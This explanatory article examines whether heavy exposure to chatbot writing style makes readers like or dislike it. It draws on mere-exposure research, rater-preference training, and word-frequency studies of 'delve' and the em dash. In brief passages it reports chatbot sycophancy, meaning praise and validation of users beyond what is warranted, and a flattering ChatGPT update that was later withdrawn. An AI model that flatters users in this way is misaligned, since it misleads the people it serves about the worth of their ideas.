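# Backlash against recognizable AI style: does heavy exposure to chatbots breed dislike or preference?

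## What repeated exposure does to liking

Many readers now recognize the writing of chatbots such as ChatGPT on sight. Chatbots favor certain words and sentence structures, use many em dashes and a lot of bold type, and respond enthusiastically to ordinary questions. AI style is the wording, punctuation, layout and tone that readers have learned to associate with chatbots. A marker is a single feature of that style, such as the word "delve", that readers take as a sign of machine authorship.

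Psychology gives grounds for expecting that people who read chatbot prose every day could come to either prefer it or despise it. People tend to grow fond of things they meet often, which is called an acquired preference, but they also get sick of things. According to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, ChatGPT had reached 800 million weekly users, and 22 percent of the people the Institute surveyed in six countries used it every week. Since 2024, many readers have complained openly about the chatbot style, and some call the output "slop", a derogatory word for low-quality or low-effort machine-made content.

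Whether repeated exposure makes people like or dislike AI style can affect how future chatbots write, because companies train them on human choices. If the people who judge chatbot answers come to prefer AI style, they will reward it, and the next model will write more of it for a larger public. Widespread dislike could slow that cycle, but only if the judges share it and it affects their choices.

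### From a rater's choice to a chatbot's manner

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of human writing. This base model can continue almost any text but has no settled way of answering a question. The developer then shows raters, who may be paid workers or ordinary users, two answers to the same request and asks them to pick the better one. According to the Reuters Institute, companies often outsource this repetitive work to the Global South and pay little for it. The collected choices are called preference data.

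No company could pay people to judge every answer that a model produces during training. The developer therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what a rater would choose. It gives each answer a score, written r below, and in the usual formulation the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

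Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, a gap of 0.2 means about 55 percent, and a gap of 1 means about 73 percent. The developer then adjusts the chatbot in many small steps so that its answers earn higher scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

This last step can magnify a slight preference. If raters choose the answer with a certain flourish 55 times in 100, all else being equal, the reward model learns to score that flourish slightly higher, and training then pushes the chatbot to use it wherever it raises the score. The flourish can end up in nearly every answer, even though nobody would notice the preference in a single rater. Developers usually penalize the model for straying too far from its earlier behavior, which limits the drift but doesn't change its direction.

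Tom Juzek and Zina Ward, researchers at Florida State University, suspect that chatbots use certain words unusually often because raters slightly prefer them and training amplifies that preference, according to the Reuters Institute. When they imitated the rating procedure with their own testers, the testers preferred answers containing those words, which supports the part of the proposal about raters. The amplification is harder to observe from outside a company, though the flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and soon withdrew shows that a model's tone can change quickly.

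### The markers

Wikipedia's volunteers have compiled one of the most detailed inventories of AI style, because they have to remove it from articles. *Signs of AI writing*, the guide by Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup, lists words such as "additionally", "crucial", "delve", "pivotal", "tapestry", "testament" and "underscore". An edit that contains one of these words probably contains others. Chatbots also replace a plain "is" with "serves as" or "stands as", add phrases ending in "-ing" to explain why a fact is significant, and often use contrasts of the form "not just X, but Y". They attribute opinions to unnamed experts and end articles with challenges and future prospects.

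Excessive boldface and leftover Markdown, the formatting code that chatbots use, are also signs of chatbot writing, as is a promotional tone. In an earlier version of the guide, Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup complained that chatbots tend to write like advertisements or travel guides even when the user asks for an encyclopedic tone.

An invented reply to someone who wants to keep a sourdough starter alive puts most of this into two sentences and a greeting:

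> Great question! A sourdough starter isn't just flour and water — it's a living testament to patience. Let's delve into the key factors, each of which plays a pivotal role, highlighting the rich interplay of time and temperature.

The baker gets praise first, then an "isn't just" contrast with an em dash, then "testament", "delve", "pivotal role", a trailing "highlighting" and "interplay", but does not learn how often to feed the starter.

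No single marker proves that a chatbot wrote a text, because developers train the models on human prose and people used every item on the list first. FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) reproduces the editors' reassurance that "No one is taking your em-dashes away". The list is also biased by its purpose, since its compilers look mainly at articles, where a chatbot has little occasion to compliment anyone. Compliments are easy to notice in conversation, and researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to praise, agree with or validate the user beyond what is warranted.

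### Mere exposure

The expectation that readers will warm to AI style rests on Zajonc's *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), which proposed that repeated contact with a thing is enough to improve people's attitude toward it. By "mere" he meant contact that only makes the thing perceptible, with no reward attached. The paper opens with a newspaper story about a student who attended a class at Oregon State University inside a big black bag. The student's classmates were hostile at first, then curious, and eventually friendly.

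Zajonc's better evidence came from experiments. In the first, 72 people learned to pronounce unfamiliar seven-letter words, which he later told them were Turkish adjectives. Each word appeared on a card for about two seconds, and each person saw some words 25 times and others 10, 5, 2 or 1 times, or never. They then guessed, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each word meant something bad or good. Zajonc rotated the words through the different frequencies so that a pleasant-sounding word could not produce the result. For all twelve words, people who had seen the word more often gave it a better rating. In a second experiment, people only looked at Chinese-like characters, so practice in pronunciation could not explain the result. The effect appeared again for all but one character.

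Guessing that a word means something good is a little different from liking it, so later experimenters asked about liking directly. Gordon and Holyoak (1983) describe the typical design, in which people see some items more often than others, then rate how much they like each, and generally favor the ones they saw more often.

The gains shrink as exposures mount up. Zajonc found that ratings followed the logarithm of the number of exposures, roughly

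liking = a + b · log(n)

where n counts the exposures, a is a starting level and b is positive. Going from 1 exposure to 10 therefore adds as much as going from 10 to 100. Zajonc used the formula to explain why two other researchers, Amster and Glasman, had found no effect with ordinary English words. Someone who has already met a word a thousand times has 1,010 encounters behind her after ten more, and the difference is too small to measure. The same arithmetic bears on the markers. "Crucial" and "key" were common before chatbots existed and should gain little from overuse. "Delve" and "tapestry" were rarer, so for them a few hundred extra encounters could move a reader's attitude.

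A logarithmic curve never turns downward. Sluckin (1983) pointed out that the mere exposure hypothesis therefore implies that more contact always increases liking, other things being equal, which contradicts the proverb that familiarity breeds contempt. Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled the results of 208 experiments, favored the hypothesis over the proverb. It found a real but modest effect, with an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.07, so differences in exposure were associated with roughly 7 percent of the variation in liking.

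### Where the curve turns down

Repeated exposure can lower liking as well as raise it, as happens with an overplayed favorite song. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed an explanation for both effects in 1970, and later researchers developed it into what is often called a two-process account. The first few encounters remove people's wariness of something new and make it easier to take in, which people enjoy. Each repetition also adds some boredom. Ease grows fast and then levels off, because there is a limit to how easy something can become, while boredom keeps growing. Liking peaks when one more repetition would add as much boredom as ease, and then it declines. A decline caused by repetition itself is called satiation.

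The largest recent pooling of the evidence found this shape. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, estimated 268 curves from 81 articles and got a positive slope with a negative quadratic term, which amounts to

liking = a + b · n − c · n²

with b and c both positive. The curve climbs, reaches its top at n = b/(2c) and comes down again, an inverted U.

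Montoya and colleagues found the inverted U for all the visual stimuli but not for sounds. It appeared when each exposure lasted less than ten seconds or more than a minute, and when people gave their ratings after they had seen everything. Text is visual, which suggests that liking for AI style would eventually fall. But most adults take a little over half a minute to read a 150-word chatbot answer, which is between those two ranges. The researchers also concluded that no existing model of mere exposure adequately explains the results, so the idea that ease competes with boredom is useful, but its details are still unsettled.

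The shape of the curve also depends on attention. In *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*, Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner (2004) had some people listen closely to music while others heard it incidentally. The incidental listeners liked the pieces they had heard most often. Among the close listeners, liking for the most realistic music rose at first and then fell. The pooled curves show no such inverted U for sound, so the exception for auditory stimuli may not hold in every condition. If reading works the same way, someone who skims chatbot summaries for a fact could grow to like the style more over a long time, while an editor, a teacher marking essays or a careful rater would tire of it sooner.

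People use the word "habituation" for both halves of the curve. In discussions of chatbots, a public "habituated" to AI style has got used to it and accepts it, perhaps to the point of finding other prose odd. Some psychologists use the word for a response that weakens as the stimulus repeats, so when the response is pleasure, habituation is a loss of liking. A claim that heavy users have become habituated can therefore mean that they like the style more or that they like it less. "Acquired preference" is an unambiguous term for the first meaning, and "satiation" for the second.

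### Bad paintings

Most of these experiments used neutral stimuli, but many critics of AI style think it is bad. Alex Mahadevan, who directs a media literacy program at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told the Reuters Institute that most editors would shake their heads at machine-written text because it is empty.

In 2003, James Cutting found that students who were briefly shown lesser-known Impressionist paintings more often than famous ones came to prefer the lesser-known works more than other students did. He concluded that exposure explains much of why some works become canonical. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, suspected that quality played a larger role. They repeatedly showed people landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais and by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose glowing cottages one critic called "a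 kitsch crime against aesthetics". After repeated exposure, people liked the Kinkade paintings less, but their liking for the Millais paintings did not fall. Accounts differ on whether it rose. The University of Leeds, in *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, quotes Matthew Kieran, one of the four researchers, as saying that it did, but in their joint summary the researchers claim only that it did not fall.

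The result suggests that a longer look can expose faults. Applied to prose, it would mean that readers first mistake a chatbot's fluency for substance and notice the emptiness only after many answers. But the study used only one good painter and one bad one, which is weak evidence for a general effect. The Kinkades also resemble one another closely, so boredom with a repeated formula could have lowered their ratings as easily as a growing sense that they were bad. There is also a problem with how Meskin and colleagues chose pictures for a follow-up. They considered Armen Eloyan as a source of bad art but dropped him after they came to like his work more, because they expected bad art to become less likable with exposure. Selecting bad art this way would build the expected result into the experiment.

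Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, offer a different explanation of why repetition does less to increase liking for disliked things. In their experiments, frequent exposure made items stand out from their surroundings, which raised liking and also pushed opinions further from neutral. Both effects increase liking for something people already like, but they oppose each other for something people dislike and may cancel out. On this view, a reader who starts out indifferent to chatbot prose can come to like it, while one who found it grating from the beginning may only become surer of that.

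### From two-second cards to years of prose

None of these experiments resembles several years of using a chatbot at work, if only because they involved much less exposure. In Zajonc's first experiment, the most frequent words appeared 25 times for about two seconds each, or 50 seconds in all. A chatbot user passes that total during the first few answers.

Another difference is that the experimenters showed the same word or picture repeatedly, whereas a chatbot seldom writes the same paragraph twice. Only its style recurs, across tax advice, recipes and cover letters. People may still come to like that style, since psychologists have found that liking can spread from repeated items to new ones that resemble them. The variety probably delays boredom with the prose as a whole, but it does less to delay boredom with a fixed formula like "Great question!", which recurs word for word. These formulas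 also go out of date. Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup sorts its marker words into four periods, from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-6 in mid-2026, and though a few words last through several of them, much of the vocabulary changes within a year or two.

Chatbot use also involves more than "mere" exposure. An answer may solve a user's problem or embarrass them with an error, and their feelings about the help will affect how they feel about the style. Zajonc raised this objection to earlier research on contact between racial groups, where contact came with cooperation and other rewards, so nobody could tell what effect contact alone had. A survey showing that heavy chatbot users like the prose would have the same problem, because they are mostly people who find chatbots useful.

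The effect of exposure may also depend on how often the surrounding items appear. Mrkva and Van Boven compared older experiments in which people had seen Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated these characters 0.77 when the other characters had appeared three times, 0.20 when the others had appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when the others had appeared 243 times. Because those figures come from separate studies, Mrkva and Van Boven then varied relative and absolute frequency independently. Relative frequency affected liking, while absolute frequency had no significant effect. If that carries over to prose, liking for AI style would increase most while the style is frequent but still surrounded by human writing. It would no longer stand out to a reader who sees hardly anything else.

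The nearest parallel in Zajonc's review to long contact with a whole style is a 1924 study in which Moore and Gilliland played jazz and classical records to students once a week for 25 weeks. The students came to like the classical records more, but their liking for the jazz did not change. Zajonc had reservations about such classroom studies, where the instructor often ran the experiment, sometimes announced his own preferences and let students answer aloud. Trials that followed users of warm and agreeable chatbots for weeks are a closer parallel. The laboratory work supports only the fairly limited conclusion that contact changes liking, usually upward at first and sometimes downward later. It cannot establish how many emails or summaries someone has to read before their liking peaks.

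### Three routes to dislike

Repetition is only one of at least three possible causes when a reader says she is sick of chatbot prose, and the causes have different consequences for how far an acquired preference can go.

If satiation causes the dislike, it should be strongest among people who have read the most text in this style. It should also persist in a blind comparison, in which readers judge texts without being told which a machine wrote, because an overused phrase is just as tiresome without a label. And it should ease after a break, since boredom fades with time away, as it does with an overplayed song.

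Source stigma is dislike of a text because of who or what the reader thinks produced it, regardless of its wording. A reader may resent that nobody bothered to write to him personally, or may object to the companies that built the AI. The dislike should disappear if the source is hidden, and human writing falsely labeled as AI should provoke the same hostility. A reader can hold this attitude and still have a fully developed taste for AI style.

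Inferred insincerity applies to fewer features of AI style. Praise implies that somebody has formed a good opinion, and a reader who decides that nobody has will take the compliment as manipulation or noise. The resulting dislike should therefore attach to compliments, enthusiasm and professions of concern, and it should be strongest where the praise is least deserved. It should not extend to layout or to punctuation such as em dashes, because these don't imply an opinion of anyone.

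| Route to dislike | What causes it | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Satiation | Repetition of the style | Heavily exposed readers dislike the style even in blind comparisons, and the dislike eases after a break |
| Source stigma | Belief that a machine produced the text | The dislike vanishes when the source is hidden, and human text with an AI label attracts it |
| Inferred insincerity | Praise or warmth that the reader thinks nobody means | The dislike attaches to praise and spares punctuation |

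The predictions are harder to separate in a test than on paper. Repetition can cause suspicion as well as boredom, since a user who gets the same compliment for a good idea and a foolish one learns that it means little. Poor quality could also explain the dislike. A reader who has noticed that the prose is empty will reject it in a blind comparison, just as a satiated reader would. Only a break distinguishes the two, because satiation should fade after a month away, but the prose will still be empty.

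Removing the label in a blind comparison does not hide the source from experienced judges. Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup cites a 2025 preprint in which a group of expert annotators identified 90 percent of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged only 3.3 percent of human ones, while people who seldom used chatbots did little better than chance. Because experienced judges can recognize AI text by its markers, a blind comparison cannot distinguish their source stigma from satiation. A safer test is to show the same text to two groups under different labels, so that any difference in liking must come from the label.

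The reason for the dislike matters a good deal for training chatbots. A rater who compares two chatbot answers normally knows that a machine wrote both. Source stigma lowers the rater's opinion of both equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. A rater could therefore detest machine writing on principle and still supply preference data that favors AI style. Satiation can affect the choice if one answer has fewer overused phrases, and distrust of praise can affect it if one contains less flattery.

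## "Delve" and other marker words: their rise and retreat

Marker words in scientific papers provide the best-dated evidence of how people respond to AI style, because databases hold millions of dated papers and many researchers use chatbots to edit their prose. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, "delve" and similar words spread rapidly through the literature. Some became rarer again once people had learned to recognize them.

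### The surge after ChatGPT

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, measured the change in biomedical abstracts. They extended each word's earlier trend past ChatGPT's release and compared it with the actual count. One way to express the difference is as a ratio:

excess ratio = observed frequency / projected frequency

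A word whose frequency follows its earlier trend has a ratio of about 1. After ChatGPT's release, the ratios of many words not tied to any subject rose far above that. In a February 2025 version of the study, which covers 14 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024, Kobak and colleagues estimate that authors put at least 10 percent of the 2024 abstracts through a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The share could be higher, because a model can revise an abstract without adding any telltale word. LLMs affected the literature more than the Covid pandemic did, which gave medical authors a new subject.

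Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, tracked twelve such words in six databases. In Scopus, a large index of research, "delve" and its variants appeared in the title, abstract or keywords of 0.07 percent of papers in 2022 and 1.05 percent in 2024. "Underscore" rose from 0.25 to 2.87 percent and "intricate" from 0.14 to 1.20 percent. These increases of roughly 1,360, 1,060 and 730 percent are so large partly because the words were rare in 2022. Plainer words with similar meanings grew much less. "Investigate" gained 9 percent and "complex" 18 percent, though "highlight" gained 86 percent.

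The words also began to appear together. In 2022, about 7 percent of biomedical full texts that contained "delve" also contained "underscore", compared with 59 percent in 2024. A new research topic might make one of these words popular, but it is unlikely to popularize a whole set of words that have little in common except that chatbots favor them.

### Spring 2024

In March and April 2024, several groups of researchers published lists of words suspected of marking AI-written text. Gray (2025) reports in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* that the first group found reviewers for AI conferences had used some common adjectives ten to thirty times more often in 2023 than in earlier years. Its list included "commendable", "meticulous" and "intricate", and its next paper added "pivotal", "realm" and "showcasing". Gray, who wrote one of the spring papers, says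 the findings were widely discussed on social media and in publications for researchers.

Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked word frequencies month by month in 1.3 million abstracts from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. The words on the first group's two lists started to become less common almost at once, in April 2024, and so did "delve". "Significant" and "additionally" kept becoming more common. Both were on a list that Geng and Trotta had published that same April in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024). That paper got much less attention, with 11 citations when they later checked, compared with 87 and 58 for the first group's papers. The frequency of "is" and "are", which chatbots tend to avoid, also kept falling.

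Geng and Trotta conclude that publicity gave certain words a bad reputation, and that authors removed those words while continuing to use chatbots. An author can easily delete them by hand or ask the chatbot to avoid them. When Geng and Trotta asked a small OpenAI model to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", the words became rarer in its output, although a few still appeared.

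Geng and Trotta partly acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. The publicized words were rare, while "significant" is so common in papers that nobody would suspect an author for using it. Authors may therefore have avoided the words that stood out, whether or not they had seen a list. A better test would compare two equally rare words that chatbots overuse to the same degree, only one of which had become notorious. "Delve" is missing from the words that Geng and Trotta tabulate from the spring papers, so it probably became notorious through other sources, and it is harder to establish when.

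### The counts up to 2026

By 2026 some markers had almost vanished and others were more common than ever. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analyzed the full text of 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. They compared the later frequency of 17 markers from an earlier study with the average for 2021 and 2022. Eleven had more than doubled by 2024. In 2026 only six were more than double the average, and seven of the original eleven had fallen below the average itself, so at least two of the six had doubled only after 2024.

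"Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Intricate", "realm", "unveil" and "showcase" also rose and fell. "Underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 in 2022 to 0.83 in 2024 and 1.23 in 2026, and "enhance", "emphasize" and "nuance" stayed high. Papers that quote chatbots did not cause the surge, since CHI papers that never mentioned language models in their abstracts or introductions still used "delve" 0.59 times per 10,000 words in 2024, compared with 0.76 in papers that did.

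In engineering, the decline came later and affected other words. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, collected 1.8 million articles and counted 31 markers in the available abstracts. The markers appeared 25.9 times per 10,000 words in 2022 and 55.4 times in 2025, compared with the 27.0 expected for 2025 if the old trend had continued. The monthly rate peaked at 58.4 in June 2025 and dropped to 51.5 by December. Between the first and second halves of that year, "showcase" fell by 34 percent, "additionally" by 28 percent and "crucial" by 21 percent, while "robust" rose by 32 percent and "paradigm" by 78 percent. "Additionally" and "crucial" were both on Geng and Trotta's little-noticed list, so words that did not decline in the first retreat became rarer about a year later.

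Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, examined 638,937 preprint abstracts in artificial intelligence, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine, up to April 2026. They used an interrupted time series, a model that tests whether a trend changed at a given date:

frequency in month t = β0 + β1 · t + β2 · I + β3 · T

Here, I is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterward, and T counts the months since the release. β1 is the slope before the release, β2 the sudden jump and β3 the change in slope. "Across" and "align" turned upward in all four fields, but "underscore" did so only in medicine. "Delve" rose steeply and then receded, but the model allows only one change of slope, so its estimates for the word were negative and not significantly different from zero.

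Kosch and colleagues also found "across" among the words that best distinguished recent CHI papers from older ones. Few readers would suspect an author of using a chatbot because of a preposition, and the use of "across", unlike that of "delve", has kept rising.

### Did authors avoid the words, or did models stop producing them?

The counts may have fallen because authors avoided the words, because newer chatbots stopped producing them, or both. A general decline in chatbot use is an unlikely explanation. Gray found that the share of papers containing "additionally" never grew by more than 9 percent in a year between 2016 and 2022, then grew by 20 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. Cokyasar cites a survey by the publisher Wiley in which 84 percent of researchers reported using AI tools in August 2025, up from 57 percent a year earlier.

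Kosch and colleagues favor the explanation that the models changed. They argue that authors hiding their chatbot use would have dropped all the markers, whereas CHI authors dropped only some. This argument is weak because authors can avoid only the words they know to be suspicious, and "delve" is much more notorious than "enhance". The study also measured published papers and never tested what the models produce. Still, if authors were cutting known markers, it is hard to explain why "underscore" kept rising even though it appeared in several studies of chatbot vocabulary. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that authors leave it in because it sounds more natural in academic prose than "delve" does.

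Some researchers attributed the fall of "delve" to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began in April, and that a new model would have taken some time to affect published abstracts. The one-month difference is weak evidence, especially since a company can adjust a chatbot between named releases.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested the models more directly in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. They had successive OpenAI models edit texts by human authors and measured which words became more frequent. "Delve" ranked at or near the top, and in a 2026 version of the study they report that the models' preference for it weakened markedly with GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than a year after "delve" began to disappear from abstracts, so that change came too late to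 start the decline.

GPT-5 could have contributed to the low counts in 2026. Authors submitted their CHI 2024 papers in September 2023, so on the same schedule the 2026 papers were due in September 2025, a few weeks after GPT-5 appeared. Some authors could have polished their papers with it, though they had probably drafted most of the text earlier. The engineering decline is harder to attribute to GPT-5 because articles come out months after authors write them, so a fall that started in mid-2025 reflects writing from before its release. Cokyasar says the study cannot separate changes in the tools from changes in how authors use them.

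The two explanations also overlap, because developers can read the same lists as authors and train a model to use fewer of the listed words. Publicity would then still cause the retreat, but without any effort from authors. Researchers could separate the two influences by having every version of a model revise the same abstracts, then comparing each version's word counts with those in papers written while it was in use. If the models still produced "delve" often while papers no longer contained it, authors must have removed it.

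### Unscripted speech

Unscripted speech gives a clearer view of people's own word choices, because a chatbot cannot insert words into it. Yakura and colleagues transcribed podcasts and used a classifier to select spontaneous speech, which left 824,634 episodes. To estimate how often people would have used each word without ChatGPT, they built a comparison series from other words whose frequency had moved in the same way before its release.

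In roughly the first half of 2024, "delve" was about 44 percent more common in science and technology podcasts than the comparison series predicted. The increase was 32 percent in education podcasts and 31 percent in business podcasts, but only 9 percent in a sample from all categories. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more frequent in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them by a statistically credible margin.

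An earlier study found signs of the same thing at conferences. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared more than 30,000 machine learning papers with 1,000 talks and found that "significant" had become more frequent in both. But speakers often prepare talks from written notes, so a chatbot could have supplied some of those words, which is much less likely in a podcast conversation.

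"Delve" then declined in speech too. It peaked around mid-2024 and fell below the comparison series by 15 percent in science and technology, 30 percent in business and 35 percent in the sample from all categories. This drop is the best evidence that speakers were avoiding the word. If they had merely stopped seeing it in chatbot answers, its frequency should have returned to the old level. In the sample from all categories, its use fell by far more than it had risen, so some of the people who dropped it had probably used it before ChatGPT existed.

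The evidence is not conclusive. The confidence interval for the 35 percent drop runs from 7 to 57 percent, and the comparison series becomes less reliable the further it extends past ChatGPT's release. Yakura and colleagues note that the turning point coincided with both growing public awareness of "delve" and the free release of GPT-4o, so the date alone does not establish the cause.

Other words behaved differently in speech and in writing:

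| Word | In papers | In unscripted science and technology podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| "Delve" | Surged, then returned to its 2022 frequency at CHI by 2026 | Rose, then fell below the comparison series |
| "Showcase" | Surged, then fell back at CHI and, in late 2025, in engineering | Rose and stayed high |
| "Underscore" | Surged and was still rising at CHI in 2026 | Declined after ChatGPT's release |

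"Underscore" became more common in papers but less common when researchers talked about science, which suggests that much of its growth in papers comes from editing tools rather than from researchers adopting the word themselves. People kept saying "showcase" after it had become rarer in papers, so a word that speakers have picked up can stay in speech after it declines in writing.

### Why use does not measure liking

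Word counts record only what people say or write, so the spread of these words into speech doesn't establish the kind of acquired preference that Zajonc measured by asking people for ratings. Repetition can make a word easier to recall without making it more pleasant. Yakura and colleagues attribute their results to this kind of learning, which linguists call entrenchment. It happens automatically, and speakers need not notice where a word came from.

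An experiment with 496 people shows how quickly people can adopt a chatbot's words. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When participants described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61 percent of the time and the alternative 17 percent of the time. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and the figures were still 58 and 23 percent.

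Finally, participants saw both words and picked the one they preferred. They chose the chatbot's word 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring liking, and the effect is smaller than the effect on speech. But people may pick the word that comes to mind first rather than the one they like. The words were also ordinary, with no reputation as markers, and a participant might be less ready to adopt "delve" after hearing jokes about it.

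Word counts in papers are an even weaker measure of taste, because the author may not have chosen the words. A researcher who asks a chatbot to correct her grammar may accept "underscore" along with the corrections because it sounds academic. Cokyasar found that marker words rose 88 percent above trend among authors based in countries where English is not the main language of research, and 58 percent among the rest. Cokyasar notes that country is a poor guide to an author's first language, but we would expect this difference if many authors wanted acceptable English and had no special fondness for the chatbot's vocabulary.

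Avoiding a word is an equally poor measure of being tired of it. An author may enjoy "delve" and still delete it because a reviewer might conclude that a machine wrote the paper. Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, interprets such avoidance as a way for writers to signal that they are human. Such an author is guarding against other people's source stigma and may not share it.

The pattern of the decline is also evidence against satiation, which should affect the most frequent words first. In Dimensions, a database that includes many full texts, Kousha and Thelwall found "underscore" in about 11 percent of publications from 2024 and "delve" in only 4.3 percent, yet "delve" was the word that disappeared. Boredom should also build up gradually, but the counts in preprint abstracts began to fall within weeks of the publicity. Readers might tire of a conspicuous word sooner than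 a plain one, so satiation could still have played some part. But writers' fear of looking like a machine better explains both the timing and the choice of words.

This limits how much the retreat can affect chatbot training. Authors who delete "delve" are protecting their reputations, but raters don't have that reason to reject the word.

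## The em dash and the effort to look human

The em dash is the long horizontal stroke that interrupts a sentence or adds an afterthought to it. Authors used it for centuries before chatbots, and unlike "delve", it has no meaning that could sound pretentious. Yet in 2025 it became one of the best-known signs of AI writing. Some writers now avoid it, and the reason they give is that readers might think they used AI, not that they are tired of the mark.

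### Why chatbots use so many

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve chatbot models for essays on ten everyday topics and counted the em dashes. Freeburg also counted them in eight published essays by humans and in the output of one base model, which had not yet been trained on human preferences.

| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 10.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 9.09 |
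| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 |
| Published human essays, average | 3.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model (Meta) | 0.49 |
| Llama chatbots (Meta) | 0 |

Human use varies widely around the average. One essay had 0.33 em dashes per 1,000 words and another had 17.12, a higher rate than any model in the table.

A common explanation is that chatbots learned to use the em dash from good writers. Mustafa Ocal, a computer scientist at Florida International University, defends it in an interview with Drucker (2026), *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* He argues that developers give more weight to high-quality text in training, and that celebrated authors and journalists use the em dash constantly. When the model builds its answer piece by piece, many of the polished continuations it can choose from therefore contain a dash. Ocal doesn't offer a test of this explanation. It shows how a model could pick up the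 em dash, but not why GPT-4.1 uses it about three times as often as the published essayists while the Llama chatbots don't use it at all. Ocal also wonders whether companies like the dash because it advertises their products, though he calls this just a theory.

Freeburg blames Markdown instead. In Markdown files, hyphens introduce list items and rows of hyphens separate sections, so a model may learn that a dash marks a boundary between units of meaning. When a user asks for plain prose, the model drops the headings and bullet points but keeps the em dash, because it is also ordinary punctuation. To test this, Freeburg repeated each request with an instruction not to use Markdown, headers, bullets, bold text or lists. The formatting almost vanished in all twelve models, but GPT-4.1 still produced 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words.

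That result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the instruction never mentioned dashes, and a model that used them for some other reason would also have kept them. The base model's rate of 0.49 is far below the rate in the human essays and needs no special explanation, though Freeburg treats it as a sign that the tendency exists before any human feedback.

The third possible explanation is human feedback, which Freeburg thinks amplifies habits learned from the training text. Raters may reward prose with em dashes because they find it precise and articulate, even though other readers now ridicule the habit. The large differences between companies suggest that the later stages of training matter, since the companies probably start from similar text. However, in the only model that Freeburg compared before and after those stages, the dashes disappeared. This shows that the training can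 change a model's punctuation, but we don't know whether raters like the dash, because Freeburg didn't ask any to choose between answers with and without it.

### From punctuation mark to accusation

Standard keyboards have no key for the em dash, so most people need a shortcut, a menu or autocorrect to type one. This made the mark fairly rare in ordinary writing, so a sudden increase was easy to notice.

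Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, measured the increase in em dashes across 69,632 papers on medRxiv, a server where health researchers post their work before peer review. PubMed, the largest index of medical papers, was unsuitable because it strips out most typographic punctuation. The share of medRxiv papers with at least one em dash in the Discussion section, where authors interpret their results, stayed near 4 percent through 2023, then rose to 8.0 percent in 2024 and 20.3 percent in 2025. The share barely changed in acknowledgments and data availability statements, which authors are unlikely to polish with a chatbot, so it is unlikely that medRxiv's own software inserted the dashes. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports a similar rise in press releases from the US Congress between 2021 and 2025.

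People grew more suspicious of the em dash as it spread. In 2025, social media users began to call it the "ChatGPT hyphen", and Freeburg found phrases such as "dead giveaway" and "instant tell" in discussions across Reddit, Hacker News and X. Yet the em dash kept spreading in medical preprints through most of that year, whereas "delve" had begun to disappear from abstracts within weeks of the first publicity about it. The share of Discussion sections with em dashes reached 23.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and was 20.89 percent in the first four months of 2026. The growth may have stopped, but use has not collapsed. The comparison with "delve" is imperfect because the clearest evidence on that word comes from other fields, and medical researchers may pay less attention to arguments about chatbots. Many authors may also have stopped typing em dashes while their editing tools kept inserting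 them.

In November 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that ChatGPT would obey users who told it in their settings not to use em dashes. Freeburg cites the announcement as evidence that developers can adjust a model's use of a single punctuation mark to suit users. But the change applied only to people who asked for it. Ocal said in June 2026 that the models had become better at following the instruction but that their default behavior hadn't changed much. In Freeburg's tests from February and March 2026, some models still produced em dashes after an explicit ban.

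The complaints therefore led to an exception for the people who complained, while everyone else kept getting the dash. The exception probably also made the dash weaker evidence of machine authorship. People who want to hide their use of ChatGPT can now turn the dash off, so a larger share of the remaining dashes will come from people who don't mind being caught and people who never used a chatbot.

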